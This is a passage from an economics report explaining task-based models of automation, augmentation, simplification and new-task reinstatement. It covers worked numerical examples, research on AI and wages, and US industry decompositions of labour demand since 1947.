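Machines also improve at tasks they already perform, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the deepening of automation. Restrepo gives the example of a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor, or buys faster cranes and conveyor belts. No tasks move from workers to machines, so there is a productivity effect but no displacement effect.

If machines already did the 5 percent of tasks in the earlier example and a better model cut the cost of those tasks by 27 percent, output would again rise by 1.6 percent. The labour share would stay at 60 percent, so with capital fixed the wage bill would also rise by 1.6 percent, whereas automating the tasks for the first time cut it by 7 percent. If σ is below 1, the labour share rises, because firms spend a smaller part of their budget on the tasks that have become cheaper. All groups of workers can gain equally,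 including those who cannot change tasks, because none of them has lost any tasks.

A so-so technology can therefore come to benefit labour if engineers keep improving it after it has taken over the tasks. But with capital fixed, the cost of the machines in the worked example would have to fall to about a quarter of its original level before the wage bill recovered.

Deepening also helps explain how automation could continue for so long without steadily reducing the labour share. Restrepo cites work showing that a mix of new automation, better machines in already automated tasks and new tasks for people is consistent with the fairly stable growth of the past.

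### The composition effect across industries

So far this report has treated the economy as a single producer. In an economy with many industries, the overall labour share is the average of the industries' labour shares, weighted by each industry's share of GDP. This average changes when spending moves from one industry to another, even if no task moves between labour and capital within either industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this change the composition effect.

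Suppose manufacturing and services each make up half of GDP, with labour shares of 50 and 70 percent, so the economy's labour share is 60 percent. Automation then makes manufactured goods cheaper. If people buy only a few more of them and spend the savings on services, manufacturing may shrink to 45 percent of GDP, and the economy's labour share rises to 61 percent, before counting the tasks workers lose inside manufacturing. If people buy so many more manufactured goods that the sector grows to 55 percent of GDP, the economy's labour share falls to 59 percent.

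The composition effect can therefore raise or lower labour demand, and it appears to have been small for past automation. Restrepo reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates that automation since 1980 raised the general level of wages by about 6 percent and changed the mix of industries only slightly.

Spending also moves between firms within an industry, so it is risky to judge a technology by the firms that adopt it. An adopter can lower its prices and take customers from its rivals. Restrepo's formula for this case implies that a firm with the savings of the worked example would employ more people than its rivals if a price cut of 1 percent raised its sales by somewhat more than 6 percent, as it might where customers can easily switch. Our bakery may hire new staff after buying its machine, while the bakery across the street cuts hours. An economist who compared the two would find a large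 gain in jobs at the first, but part of that gap would be work that had moved there from the second.

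## Augmentation: making workers better at the tasks they keep

Suppose the bakery had bought its staff better hand tools instead of a loaf-shaping machine. They would shape loaves faster, but they would still shape every one, so the threshold I would stay at 0.40 and the task content of production at 0.60. This is augmentation. Its simplest form in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is a rise in the labour multiplier A_L, which economists call labour-augmenting technology. A rise in A_K is called capital-augmenting, and "factor-augmenting" covers both.

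### The substitution effect

If the amounts of capital and labour stay the same, a small rise in A_L changes labour demand in two ways:

Productivity effect = s_L × change in log A_L

Substitution effect = ((σ − 1)/σ) × (1 − s_L) × change in log A_L

When the labour share is 60 percent, workers who become 10 percent more productive raise output by about 6 percent.

The substitution effect arises because faster workers make their tasks cheaper relative to the machines' tasks. If σ is above 1, firms shift towards the cheaper tasks and labour's share of income grows. If σ is below 1, firms can't make much use of the extra work. Bakers who shape loaves faster are of little help unless the machines also mix more dough, so part of the gain goes to the owners of the mixers. At σ = 1 there is no substitution effect.

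The sum of the two effects is

Change in log labour demand = [1 − (1 − s_L)/σ] × change in log A_L,

which is positive when σ > 1 − s_L. In words, augmentation raises the demand for labour if tasks substitute for one another easily enough, and the minimum is capital's share of income. The minimum is low when labour has a large share, because output then grows a lot and capital's tasks are a smaller bottleneck.

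With a labour share of 60 percent, σ must exceed 0.4 for the wage bill to rise. If σ is 0.5, a 10 percent increase in workers' productivity raises output by 5.8 percent, but the labour share falls to 57.7 percent and the wage bill rises by only 1.7 percent. If σ is 0.3, the wage bill falls by 4 percent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo consider the condition plausible, but it has become harder to meet. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report that labour's share of American national income fell from 58 to 52 percent between 1981 and 2016. This raises the minimum for σ from 0.42 to 0.48. The condition may not matter in the long run. If capital can grow until its rental price returns to its original level, workers who are 10 percent more productive earn 10 percent more, whatever the value of σ.

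A rise in A_K increases labour demand by (1 − s_L)/σ times the improvement, for any value of σ. It amounts to deepening automation in every task machines perform.

Augmentation can still change the task content indirectly. It makes labour effectively cheaper, so a machine that was only slightly cheaper than a worker may no longer be worth buying.

### More jobs or fewer in an occupation

A_L applies to all labour, whereas most tools help the members of one occupation. Acemoglu and colleagues use the example of an electric cable stripper, which lets an electrician finish an installation sooner. As with the better drill, the effect of such a tool on jobs in the occupation depends largely on how strongly customers respond to a lower price.

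Suppose a town has 100 cable installers and the tool makes each of them 25 percent faster. Hourly pay stays the same, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If wages are the only cost of an installation, the price falls by 20 percent. If wages are half the cost and materials the other half, the price falls by 10 percent. The table shows how many installers the town then needs.

| Rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price | Wages are the whole cost | Wages are half the cost |
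|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 89 | 84 |
| 1 percent | 100 | 89 |
| 2 percent | 125 | 99 |
| 3 percent | 156 | 110 |

If a tool lets each worker produce 25 percent more, employment grows only if sales rise by more than 25 percent. When wages are the whole cost, sales must rise by more than 1 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. When wages are half the cost, sales must rise by a little more than 2 percent, because the tool lowers the price less. A tool that greatly speeds up a small part of an expensive service is therefore likely to reduce the number of people who do that part.

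The example assumes that installers can find other work at the same pay. If all 100 stay in the trade, their earnings adjust instead. If wages are the only cost and the response is 0.5 percent, the price must fall by 36 percent before customers buy everything the installers can now produce, and each installer earns a fifth less. With a response of 2 percent, the price falls by 11 percent and each earns 12 percent more.

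### Five types of technology

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson wanted to know which technologies make workers' expertise more valuable. They define expertise as the know-how a particular task requires. It commands a high wage only if the task is worth paying for and few people can do it. School crossing guards in the United States earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days.

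They sort technologies into five types:

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | May rise or fall, depending on prices | Roughly unchanged |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall, depending on prices | Roughly unchanged |
| Automation | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
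| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises |
| Expertise-levelling | Pulse oximeter | May rise for newcomers and fall for those who did the task before | May rise or fall |

The labour share is only roughly unchanged because the substitution effect moves it whenever σ differs from 1. In the example above, where σ is 0.5, the share moved by about two percentage points.

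An expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do a task that used to require more expert ones. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen once took a phlebotomist to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can take the measurement alone. Because the task already existed, technicians may gain partly at the expense of the people who used to do it. Some of those people can take on harder work, as when doctors use the time saved for more complex cases.

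Real tools often combine several types. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI systems for aircraft mechanics, who need federal certification and earned a median of $79,000 in the United States in 2024. A system that guides anyone through a repair would destroy the value of the certificate, even if airlines hired more people. A system that helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults would extend their expertise, but it would also help juniors compete with veterans. A system that teaches mechanics to service spacecraft would prepare them for work that hardly anyone does yet, so few existing workers would lose out.

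Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and only technologies that create new tasks always qualify. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that he does not know what pro-worker AI is and doubts that anyone does. The ride-hailing apps Uber and Lyft show why the term is awkward. Between 2000 and 2018 the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 percent, while their average earnings fell relative to other workers'. Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably explain both trends, because drivers no longer needed to know the streets or own a taxi licence. They do not count the apps as pro-worker, although they grant that the newcomers who benefited now vastly outnumber the drivers who lost. Their definition depends on what happens to the value of existing expertise, which is a narrower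 question than whether workers as a whole are better off.

### Which tasks a job loses

Many tools help a worker by automating part of her job, as accounting software does with a clerk's sums. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on her pay depends on whether the software automates the easy parts of the job or the hard ones.

They depart from Acemoglu and Restrepo's model by assuming that tasks come in bundles. Workers must do every task in their occupation that machines do not. They differ in expertise, and each can do any task up to their own level but none above it, so only workers who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation. Every occupation also contains some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, which anyone can do and machines cannot.

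Automation in this model starts with the easier expert tasks and works upwards. At first, possibly for years, it raises pay in an occupation, because machines do more of the supporting work and people without the necessary expertise still cannot enter. When machines take over the hardest task, workers no longer need that expertise. Pay then drops abruptly to the level of unskilled work, even if the technology has advanced steadily, and employment jumps as new people enter.

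Accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States fit the argument well. Computers took over routine work from both, leaving accounting clerks mostly with problem-solving and inventory clerks with counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018 the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. A model based only on how much routine work each occupation lost would predict similar changes for both.

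To test the argument more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They used a language model's numerical representations of meaning to identify which tasks had disappeared, stayed or been added. They then scored the expertise of each task by its vocabulary. Rare words that belong to one field, such as "elasticity", count as expert. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it counts for less. The score is cruder for some jobs, such as managers', whose tasks come out as inexpert because their descriptions use vague phrases like "improve efficiency".

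Among occupations that gained or lost similar numbers of tasks, a rise in average expertise of a tenth of a standard deviation predicts about 1.8 percent higher pay and 5 percent fewer jobs. An occupation's average expertise rises when it loses inexpert tasks and falls when it loses expert ones. Separately, 10 percent more tasks predicts about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more jobs, which is the direction Acemoglu and Restrepo's model implies.

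These results support the argument, but with some reservations. Changes in expertise explain only about 4 percent of the differences in wage growth after controlling for the other factors in the comparison. The evidence on employment comes from tasks that disappeared, since the expertise of newly added tasks has no clear effect. Autor and Thompson also cannot separate pay increases for people already in an occupation from increases in average pay that occurred because less qualified workers left it or never joined.

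Another possible explanation for the accounting clerks is that firms needed only so much bookkeeping, and software let fewer people do it, as in the upper rows of the installers' table. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming that a 1 percent fall in price always raises an occupation's sales by more than 1 percent, though they acknowledge that the alternative is plausible.

Technology's effect on an occupation can also reverse over time. The AI essay *Beyond Job Displacement* describes how inventory systems removed most of the thinking from Amazon's warehouse jobs, and the number of those jobs then multiplied. Amazon now aims to replace more than half a million of them with robots, and the remaining jobs may become more technical, scarcer and better paid.

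### Simplification

Technology can also make a task easier without taking it away from people. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this "simplification" and build a model to estimate its effect on wages. Several experiments with AI assistants, in which less skilled workers gained the most, motivated their work.

In the model each task requires certain levels of manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker who falls short of a requirement is less productive:

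Productivity relative to a fully qualified worker = exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

A worker who falls one level short of a task's requirement in a single skill is 4 percent less productive, while one who falls two levels short is 16 percent less productive and one who falls three levels short is 33 percent less productive. If AI lowers the requirement by one level, the worker three levels short becomes about 25 percent more productive, the worker one level short gains less than 5 percent, and a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing. By contrast, augmentation in this model makes everyone at the task more productive by the same proportion.

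Althoff and Reichardt used the careers of Americans in a survey that began in 1979 to estimate how skills affect pay. They then used language models to estimate what AI could do for each of 19,530 tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers a quarter of their time on average and can perform 22 percent of tasks by itself. The most common change in a skill requirement in that scenario is a reduction of one level.

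In that scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent in the long run. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24 percent, compared with 13 percent under slow progress and 33 percent under rapid progress. Augmentation raises average wages by about 22 percent and automation raises them by 8 percent. Simplification lowers them by about 3 percent, because people who do easier tasks learn less from them, but without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

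Simplification also produces the pattern Autor and Thompson found, in which occupations that become easier to enter gain jobs but their relative pay falls. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills hold up best.

The estimated gain in average wages depends heavily on the assumption that every worker uses AI at no cost. Althoff and Reichardt infer adoption costs of 22 to 28 percent of a worker's output from surveys of AI use in 2024. Including these costs shrinks the gain from 28 percent to 0.3 percent. The costs will probably fall as people get used to the technology, so 0.3 percent is a cautious estimate. The result for inequality is less sensitive to adoption costs, since the ratio still falls by 15 percent. In a November 2025 version of the paper, average wages rose by 24 percent and simplification already explained all of the equalising effect.

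The results also depend on judgements of what AI can do that come from AI models, although these agree fairly well with human ratings. As a further check, Althoff and Reichardt looked at job advertisements and found that employers asked for noticeably less expertise after 2022 in occupations that the measure rates as easier to simplify, with no such trend before. The model has no new tasks and no unemployment, so people who leave shrinking occupations always find work. It also leaves out income from capital and from running a business, which could make incomes more unequal even as wages become more equal.

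### How helping low-skilled workers can widen the gap

Acemoglu is less hopeful in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He shows that AI may increase inequality if it creates no new tasks for low-skilled workers, even when it makes them more productive at some of their tasks.

The reason is the same as for the cable installers. Suppose low-skilled workers earn 40 percent of all income and high-skilled workers 60 percent, each group keeps to its own tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between the two sets of tasks is 0.5. If a tool makes the low-skilled group 25 percent more productive, output rises by about 9 percent, but low-skilled tasks become so much cheaper that low-skilled wages fall by 5 percent. High-skilled wages rise by 18 percent, although the tool did nothing for those workers directly. The condition σ > 1 − s_L applies here too, with the high-skilled group in the place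 of capital, and it fails because 0.5 is less than 0.6.

If the elasticity were 1.57, the value Althoff and Reichardt use between occupations, the same tool would raise low-skilled wages by 15 percent and high-skilled wages by 6 percent. The elasticity is probably not the main reason for their result, because they find much the same effect on inequality when they set it at 0.90 between occupations in the same industry. A more important reason is that low-skilled workers in their model can move into occupations they couldn't do before, whereas in the example they can only produce more of what they already made.

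Whether workers can move into new tasks depends partly on the law. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson point out that the American Medical Association has for decades opposed letting nurse practitioners take on more of doctors' work, although they can handle many of the diagnostic and treatment tasks once limited to doctors. If only a doctor may sign a diagnosis, a tool that enables a nurse to make one does little to raise her pay.

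## Reinstatement: how new tasks bring people back

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describe five types of technology, of which only those that create new tasks always make human expertise more valuable. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, such a technology raises N, the top end of the line of tasks.

### A rise in N

When N rises from 1 to 1.05, people take on the new tasks between 1 and 1.05, and the tasks between 0 and 0.05, which machines performed, disappear. For example, the bakery might start selling cakes through an app. Somebody then has to photograph the cakes and reply to customers' messages, and the bakery no longer needs the answering machine that recorded telephone orders.

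In the worked example with σ = 1, automation moved the threshold I from 0.40 to 0.45 and cut the labour share from 60 to 55 percent. If N now rises to 1.05, the task content of production is

Γ = N − I = 1.05 − 0.45 = 0.60

and the labour share is back at 60 percent. Γ rises for other values of σ too, because labour's sum in the formula gains tasks and the machines' sum loses them.

Output also goes up. With fixed amounts of capital and labour, and σ still equal to 1,

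Change in log output = share of tasks that are new × log of [(R ÷ A_K γ_K(N − 1)) ÷ (W ÷ A_L γ_L(N))].

The numerator is the cost of producing one unit of the oldest task with a machine, and the denominator is the cost of producing one unit of the newest task with a person. Firms adopt a new task only if it is cheaper than the one it replaces, so the logarithm is positive. If the new tasks cost 10 percent less than the old ones on average, output rises by about 0.5 percent.

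| | Before | After automation | After automation and new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Output | 100 | 101.6 | 102.1 |
| Rental price of capital | 100 | 114 | 102 |
| Wage bill | 60 | 55.9 | 61.3 |

Almost all of the recovery in the wage bill comes from the rise in the labour share. The wage bill would have reached 61 even if the new tasks had saved nothing. With capital fixed, automation had to cut the cost of a task by about 80 percent before it raised demand for labour, whereas a new task for people raises it even if the saving is tiny.

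### Why new tasks might keep pace with automation

The arithmetic does not explain why inventors would create tasks as fast as machines take them over. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) argue that automation itself makes new tasks more profitable, because it raises productivity by more than it raises wages.

In the worked example with capital fixed, automation made machines 14 percent more expensive and workers 7 percent cheaper. A further machine that would have saved a firm 30 percent now saves only 14 percent. A new task for workers that would only have matched the cost of the machine-performed task it replaces now costs almost a fifth less, so inventors have more reason to develop it. Once capital has grown and its rental price has returned to its original level, wages are 2.6 percent higher than before automation, so workers are no longer cheaper. But output is 12 percent higher, so a new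 product has a larger market, while the workers who make it cost only slightly more.

In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, an earlier version of the 2018 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) work out where these incentives lead. If the rental price of capital is not too low relative to wages, the economy settles on a path where N and I rise together and the labour share is stable. When automation temporarily outpaces the creation of new tasks, further automation becomes less profitable and new tasks become more profitable until the balance returns. If capital is cheap enough, however, firms end up automating everything. The return to balance can also be hard on some workers, because inequality increases both when automation is fast and when many new tasks arrive. Acemoglu and Restrepo concede that there is no guarantee the balancing force is strong enough.

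Tax rules can weaken reinstatement by steering research toward automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the United States taxes wages and subsidises equipment. Suppose an hour's work costs $20 whether a person or a machine does it. A 10 percent tax on wages raises the cost of the person to $22, and a 10 percent subsidy for equipment lowers the cost of the machine to $18. The firm then saves $4 an hour by automating, although the economy saves nothing, and inventors can profit by selling firms the technology to do so. Wages that include a rent distort research in the same direction.

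Research fashions matter too. If engineers and their investors judge a machine by how closely it matches a person, they will pay less attention to tools that give people something new to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that AI research has leaned this way. This is harder to show than the effect of a tax, because nobody can observe the new tasks that inventors never attempted. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data point to weaker reinstatement in the United States since the late 1980s.

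### Counting new job titles

Economists cannot observe new tasks directly, so they track new job titles. Jeffrey Lin (2011) counted new work by comparing successive editions of an official index of titles, and *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 1940 to 2018.

People who fill in the American census describe their jobs in their own words. Clerks look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 titles, which groups the titles into a few hundred official occupations. When clerks repeatedly find a title they cannot classify, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. When counting new titles, Autor and colleagues excluded those that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer", because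 the index already had "software developer".

They estimate that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles that did not exist in the 1940 index. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau does not report how many people hold each title. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new and a million people work in it, they count 300,000 of them as doing new work. The 1940 census records, which show the job titles people reported, allow a check on this method. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of their workers in those titles, though the increase was less than one for one.

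Counting titles misses new tasks inside old jobs. Tellers who began to spend their days explaining financial services kept the same title. The method can also count a growing job as a new one. Restaurants had employed sommeliers for generations, but "sommelier" entered the index only in 2010 because the job had become common enough to include. And since the Census Bureau seldom removes obsolete titles, the index doesn't show which work has disappeared, so lost work can't be subtracted from the 60 percent to find the net effect of technology.

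The method is least reliable on timing. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the data behind *New Frontiers* to find the share of labour in each decade's new job titles. Titles from the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent in 1990, and titles from the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000. Lin's own estimates, which compare different editions, fell from 8.2 to 4.4 percent over the same years. New work therefore sped up in the 1990s by one measure and slowed down by the other. The Bureau hardly updated the index between 2000 and 2010, and it adds new work late in any case. The long-run total is much more reliable than any estimate of whether reinstatement has recently strengthened or weakened.

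### Who gets the new work

According to Autor and colleagues, much of the new work that appeared between 1940 and 1980 was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since 1980, most of it has been in well-paid professions, with a smaller share in low-paid services. For workers without a college education, new work in personal and health services replaced most of the lost growth in middle-paid new work. Reinstatement can therefore restore the labour share without bringing back the jobs people lost.

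The new work also tends to go to different people from those who were displaced. Autor, Chin and colleagues, in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), use individual census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey data from 2011 to 2023, and find that people in new work are younger and more educated than others in the same occupation and industry. A 50-year-old machinist who loses his job is therefore unlikely to move into new work.

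New work pays more than comparable existing work. According to MIT's summary of the study, this premium is four times larger for work linked to technology than for work that reflects changing tastes or incomes, such as conference planning in 1990. The National Bureau of Economic Research digest *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* adds that the premium fades as more people learn the skill, as one would expect if the pay reflects scarce expertise. High pay for human work therefore depends on a continuing supply of new tasks.

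### Which inventions create new work

*New Frontiers* also tests whether different inventions have different effects. Autor and colleagues compared the text of every American utility patent from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. One describes the tasks its workers perform and comes from an official dictionary of occupations. The other is the list of its job titles in the census index, which stands for what the occupation produces. They call a patent automating if its text is unusually close to the tasks, and augmenting if it is unusually close to the titles. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing counts as automating for mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting for manicurists.

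"Augmenting" has a wider meaning here than "augmentation" has had so far, because it includes any invention that makes an occupation's output better or more varied, even if it does not speed up anyone's existing work. A single patent can be both augmenting and automating. For example, a patent for storing confidential information augments computer scientists and automates the work of billing clerks.

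An occupation with 10 percent more augmenting patents gained new job titles about 1.8 percent faster over a decade. Automating patents made no clear difference when the researchers accounted for both kinds. The comparison is demanding because occupations with many augmenting patents usually have many automating ones too. Jobs might also lead to patents, rather than the reverse, so the researchers looked at the part of later patenting that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. Augmenting inventions still led to new titles and more employment in an occupation, while automating inventions reduced employment and produced no new titles.

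Reinstatement also depends on demand. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new job titles in exposed occupations, while changes in the population's age sped it up where they raised demand. Ageing and similar changes help explain new jobs in personal services, which few inventions have affected. Weak demand can therefore hold back reinstatement even when the technology is favourable.

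These findings support treating displacement and reinstatement as separate forces, but they compare occupations, so they cannot show whether the two forces balance in the economy as a whole. Autor and colleagues find signs that automation has reduced employment more strongly since 1980 while the effect of augmentation has not grown, though they warn that their measures are too rough to confirm this.

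### If AI learns the new tasks too

Past machines were specialised. A loom could not take orders for cloth, so when new work appeared, people got it by default. The objection for generative AI is that this may no longer hold:

1. New tasks bring people back only if people have a comparative advantage in them.
2. A general AI system can learn tasks that its developers never designed it for.
3. It may learn new tasks about as fast as they appear.
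4. If so, new tasks raise output but do not bring people back.

The model requires people to have a comparative advantage in new tasks, but this is easier to meet than it sounds. People can have a comparative advantage in a task that AI does better, provided that AI's lead is larger in other work and there is not enough AI to do everything. The claim that AI is general is also hard to dispute, since the same system can draft a contract and write code. New tasks come with few examples to learn from, which may slow AI down, but people also lack experience with them.

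Most of the disagreement is therefore about speed. With σ = 1 and the boundary I following N at a fixed delay,

labour share = new tasks per year × years that each task stays with people.

If new tasks make up 1 percent of all tasks each year and people keep each one for 60 years, the labour share is 60 percent. If AI learns each task after five years, the share falls to 5 percent. New tasks would have to arrive twelve times as fast to offset this, but the share of workers in new job titles during the 1980s and 1990s suggests a pace of only about 0.4 to 1.1 percent a year. AI can therefore defeat reinstatement without learning new tasks instantly, if it learns them much faster than earlier machines did.

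Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, analyses the limit of this argument. (Restrepo has sat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, which develops AI, since May 2025.) Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is for him the knowledge of how to do all valuable work with computing power, or "compute". For each kind of work,

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α,

where α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. He assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task and that the total amount of compute grows without limit.

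He then separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. An economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or its price rises without limit. If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, compute would expand the work around it while the number of workers stayed the same, so the task's price would climb until AI became the cheaper way to do more of it. AI therefore enters every bottleneck. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because it does not guarantee that both sides specialise. A large country trading with a small one may well produce both goods.

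People still earn a wage, but no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If the compute that replaces an hour of a translator's hardest work rents for $8, she can earn at most $8 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Labour's share of income cannot exceed the compute needed to replace all human work divided by the sum of that amount and the compute that exists. If existing compute is nine times the amount needed, labour's share is at most 10 percent, and it tends to zero as compute keeps growing.

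Restrepo's model has a fixed list of work, so it includes no new tasks. Adding them could at most delay his result, because under his assumptions machines eventually become able to do every task at some price.

Total wages are nevertheless higher than they would be in an economy without AI. If they weren't, workers could set up their own economy and produce as before. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find the benefit to workers much less certain. Restrepo's proof compares no automation with complete automation, but today's workers start from partial automation, and machines may take their most expert tasks next. The owners of AI could also gain enough political power that pay no longer follows what workers contribute.

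### Replies to the objection

One reply is that compute may stay scarce. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have improved faster, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that, even if automation costs halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades in many visual tasks that computers can already do. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Given gains that large, scarcity seems more likely to protect wages for a while than permanently, though even temporary protection would matter a great deal to people working now.

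Another reply is that customers may want a person to do the work. Restrepo doubts this, asking whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. He argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. Thompson and colleagues respond with the example of sport, where spectators pay to see human effort, so a machine that outran every sprinter would not replace the race.

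The effect on labour depends on how much people spend on services that only people can provide as they get richer. If they always spend a fifth of their income on these services, the labour share cannot fall below roughly the portion of that fifth paid as wages. If they buy a fixed amount, the labour share shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that richer consumers shift their spending towards health care, entertainment and education. That helps labour only if consumers insist on having people provide these services, which seems more likely for a concert than for a blood test.

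Another reply is that someone has to be accountable for the work, such as by signing the accounts or the prescription, and a court can punish a person but not a program. Checking AI's work is a new task, and some chatbot users already report doing it, but it may not take many people. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a task taken over by AI still needs some human time for review and correction. If AI does all the tasks and review takes a tenth of the time they used to take, each product needs a tenth of the labour, and sales would have to grow tenfold to keep everyone busy. This protection for jobs also depends on law and custom, which a government can change if reviewers introduce more mistakes than they catch.

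### New tasks that do harm

Reinstatement measures demand for labour, and some of the work in demand harms others. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu warns that AI may create tasks with negative social value, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation. These tasks raise N like any other new tasks.

Suppose a company hires people to tune an app with AI so that its users scroll for longer. Advertisers pay $3 million more, and the new staff earn $1 million. GDP and the wage bill both go up. If the users would together have paid $5 million to avoid the lost sleep and wasted evenings, society is worse off, but the wage bill doesn't include that loss. The same problem arises with cigarette advertising.

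Harmful tasks can also create honest jobs countering them, such as "cybersecurity analyst", which entered the census index in 2018. If AI enables more people to write convincing scams, banks will hire more people to catch them, and both the scammers' helpers and the fraud investigators may appear in the statistics as new work. The investigators are useful, but much of their work only restores the safety that customers had before.

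## Measuring the effects in industry data

No statistical office records when a machine takes over a task from a person, and nobody can observe the task content of production directly. In their 2019 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo infer it from industry accounts, using each industry's value added, wage bill, wage rates and cost of capital. They calculate how much of the change in labour demand could have happened without any change in task content, and attribute the rest to automation and new tasks.

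### Splitting the growth of the wage bill

The calculation starts from the wage bill per head of population, so that a growing population does not count as rising demand for labour. Its growth has four parts:

Growth of the wage bill per head = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + change in task content.

Any growth in value added per head counts as the productivity effect. The composition effect comes from industries growing or shrinking relative to one another. The last two terms come from changes in the labour share within each industry.

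Suppose again that manufacturing and services each make up half of GDP, with labour shares of 50 and 70 percent. Some years later, manufacturing has fallen to 45 percent of GDP and its labour share to 44 percent, while the labour share in services has not changed. The economy's labour share has fallen from 60 to 58.3 percent. With the old industry weights it would have fallen to 57 percent, so the shift towards services offset part of the decline. If value added per head has grown by 8 percent, the wage bill per head has grown by about 5 percent.

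The next step is to find out how much of manufacturing's lower labour share comes from changes in prices. For each industry,

Substitution effect = (1 − σ) × (1 − s_L) × (growth of W − growth of R − growth of A_L/A_K).

The last bracket is the change in the price of labour relative to machines, adjusted for growth in workers' productivity. The accounts include W and R but not the productivity term, so Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that this term grows as fast as average labour productivity. They set σ at 0.8, an estimate by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval.

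If manufacturing wages grew 15 percent faster than the rental price of capital, and productivity accounts for 10 points of that, the remaining 5 points give a substitution effect of 0.2 × 0.5 × 5, or 0.5 percent. Prices alone would therefore have raised manufacturing's labour share by 0.5 percent, but it fell by 12.8 percent in logarithms, so the change in task content is −13.3 percent. Since manufacturing paid 42 percent of all wages at the start, this change reduces the national wage bill by about 5.5 percent.

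Finally, Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the change in task content into displacement and reinstatement. They assume that over any five years an industry either automates or adds new tasks, but not both. If an industry's average change over that period is negative, they count it as displacement, and if it is positive, as reinstatement. They then add up the industries, weighting each by its share of all wages, to get the national figures.

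### American results since 1947

| Average growth per year, in percent | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wage bill per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first forty years displacement and reinstatement cancelled out, and the wage bill grew about as fast as the economy. After 1987 displacement exceeded reinstatement, reducing the wage bill by 0.35 percent a year. Over thirty years this left it about 10 percent lower than it would have been with the same value added and unchanged task content. About two-thirds of the deterioration came from faster displacement, concentrated in manufacturing, and one-third from weaker reinstatement. The composition and substitution effects together added only about 0.1 percent a year in each period.

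Changes in task content still account for the smaller part of the slowdown. Growth in the wage bill per head fell by 1.17 percentage points, and slower growth in value added accounts for 0.86 of that. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that the changes in task content and the slower growth in value added are connected, because so-so technologies displace workers without raising output much. The decomposition is consistent with this explanation but cannot prove it.

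The "productivity effect" is also broader in the accounts than in the model, where it means the output gained from a particular technology. The accounts include all growth in value added per head, even growth from more women entering paid work after the war. Comparing the 1.54 percent with the 0.70 percent therefore does not show that automation created twice as much demand for labour as it destroyed.

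### Farm machinery, 1850 to 1910

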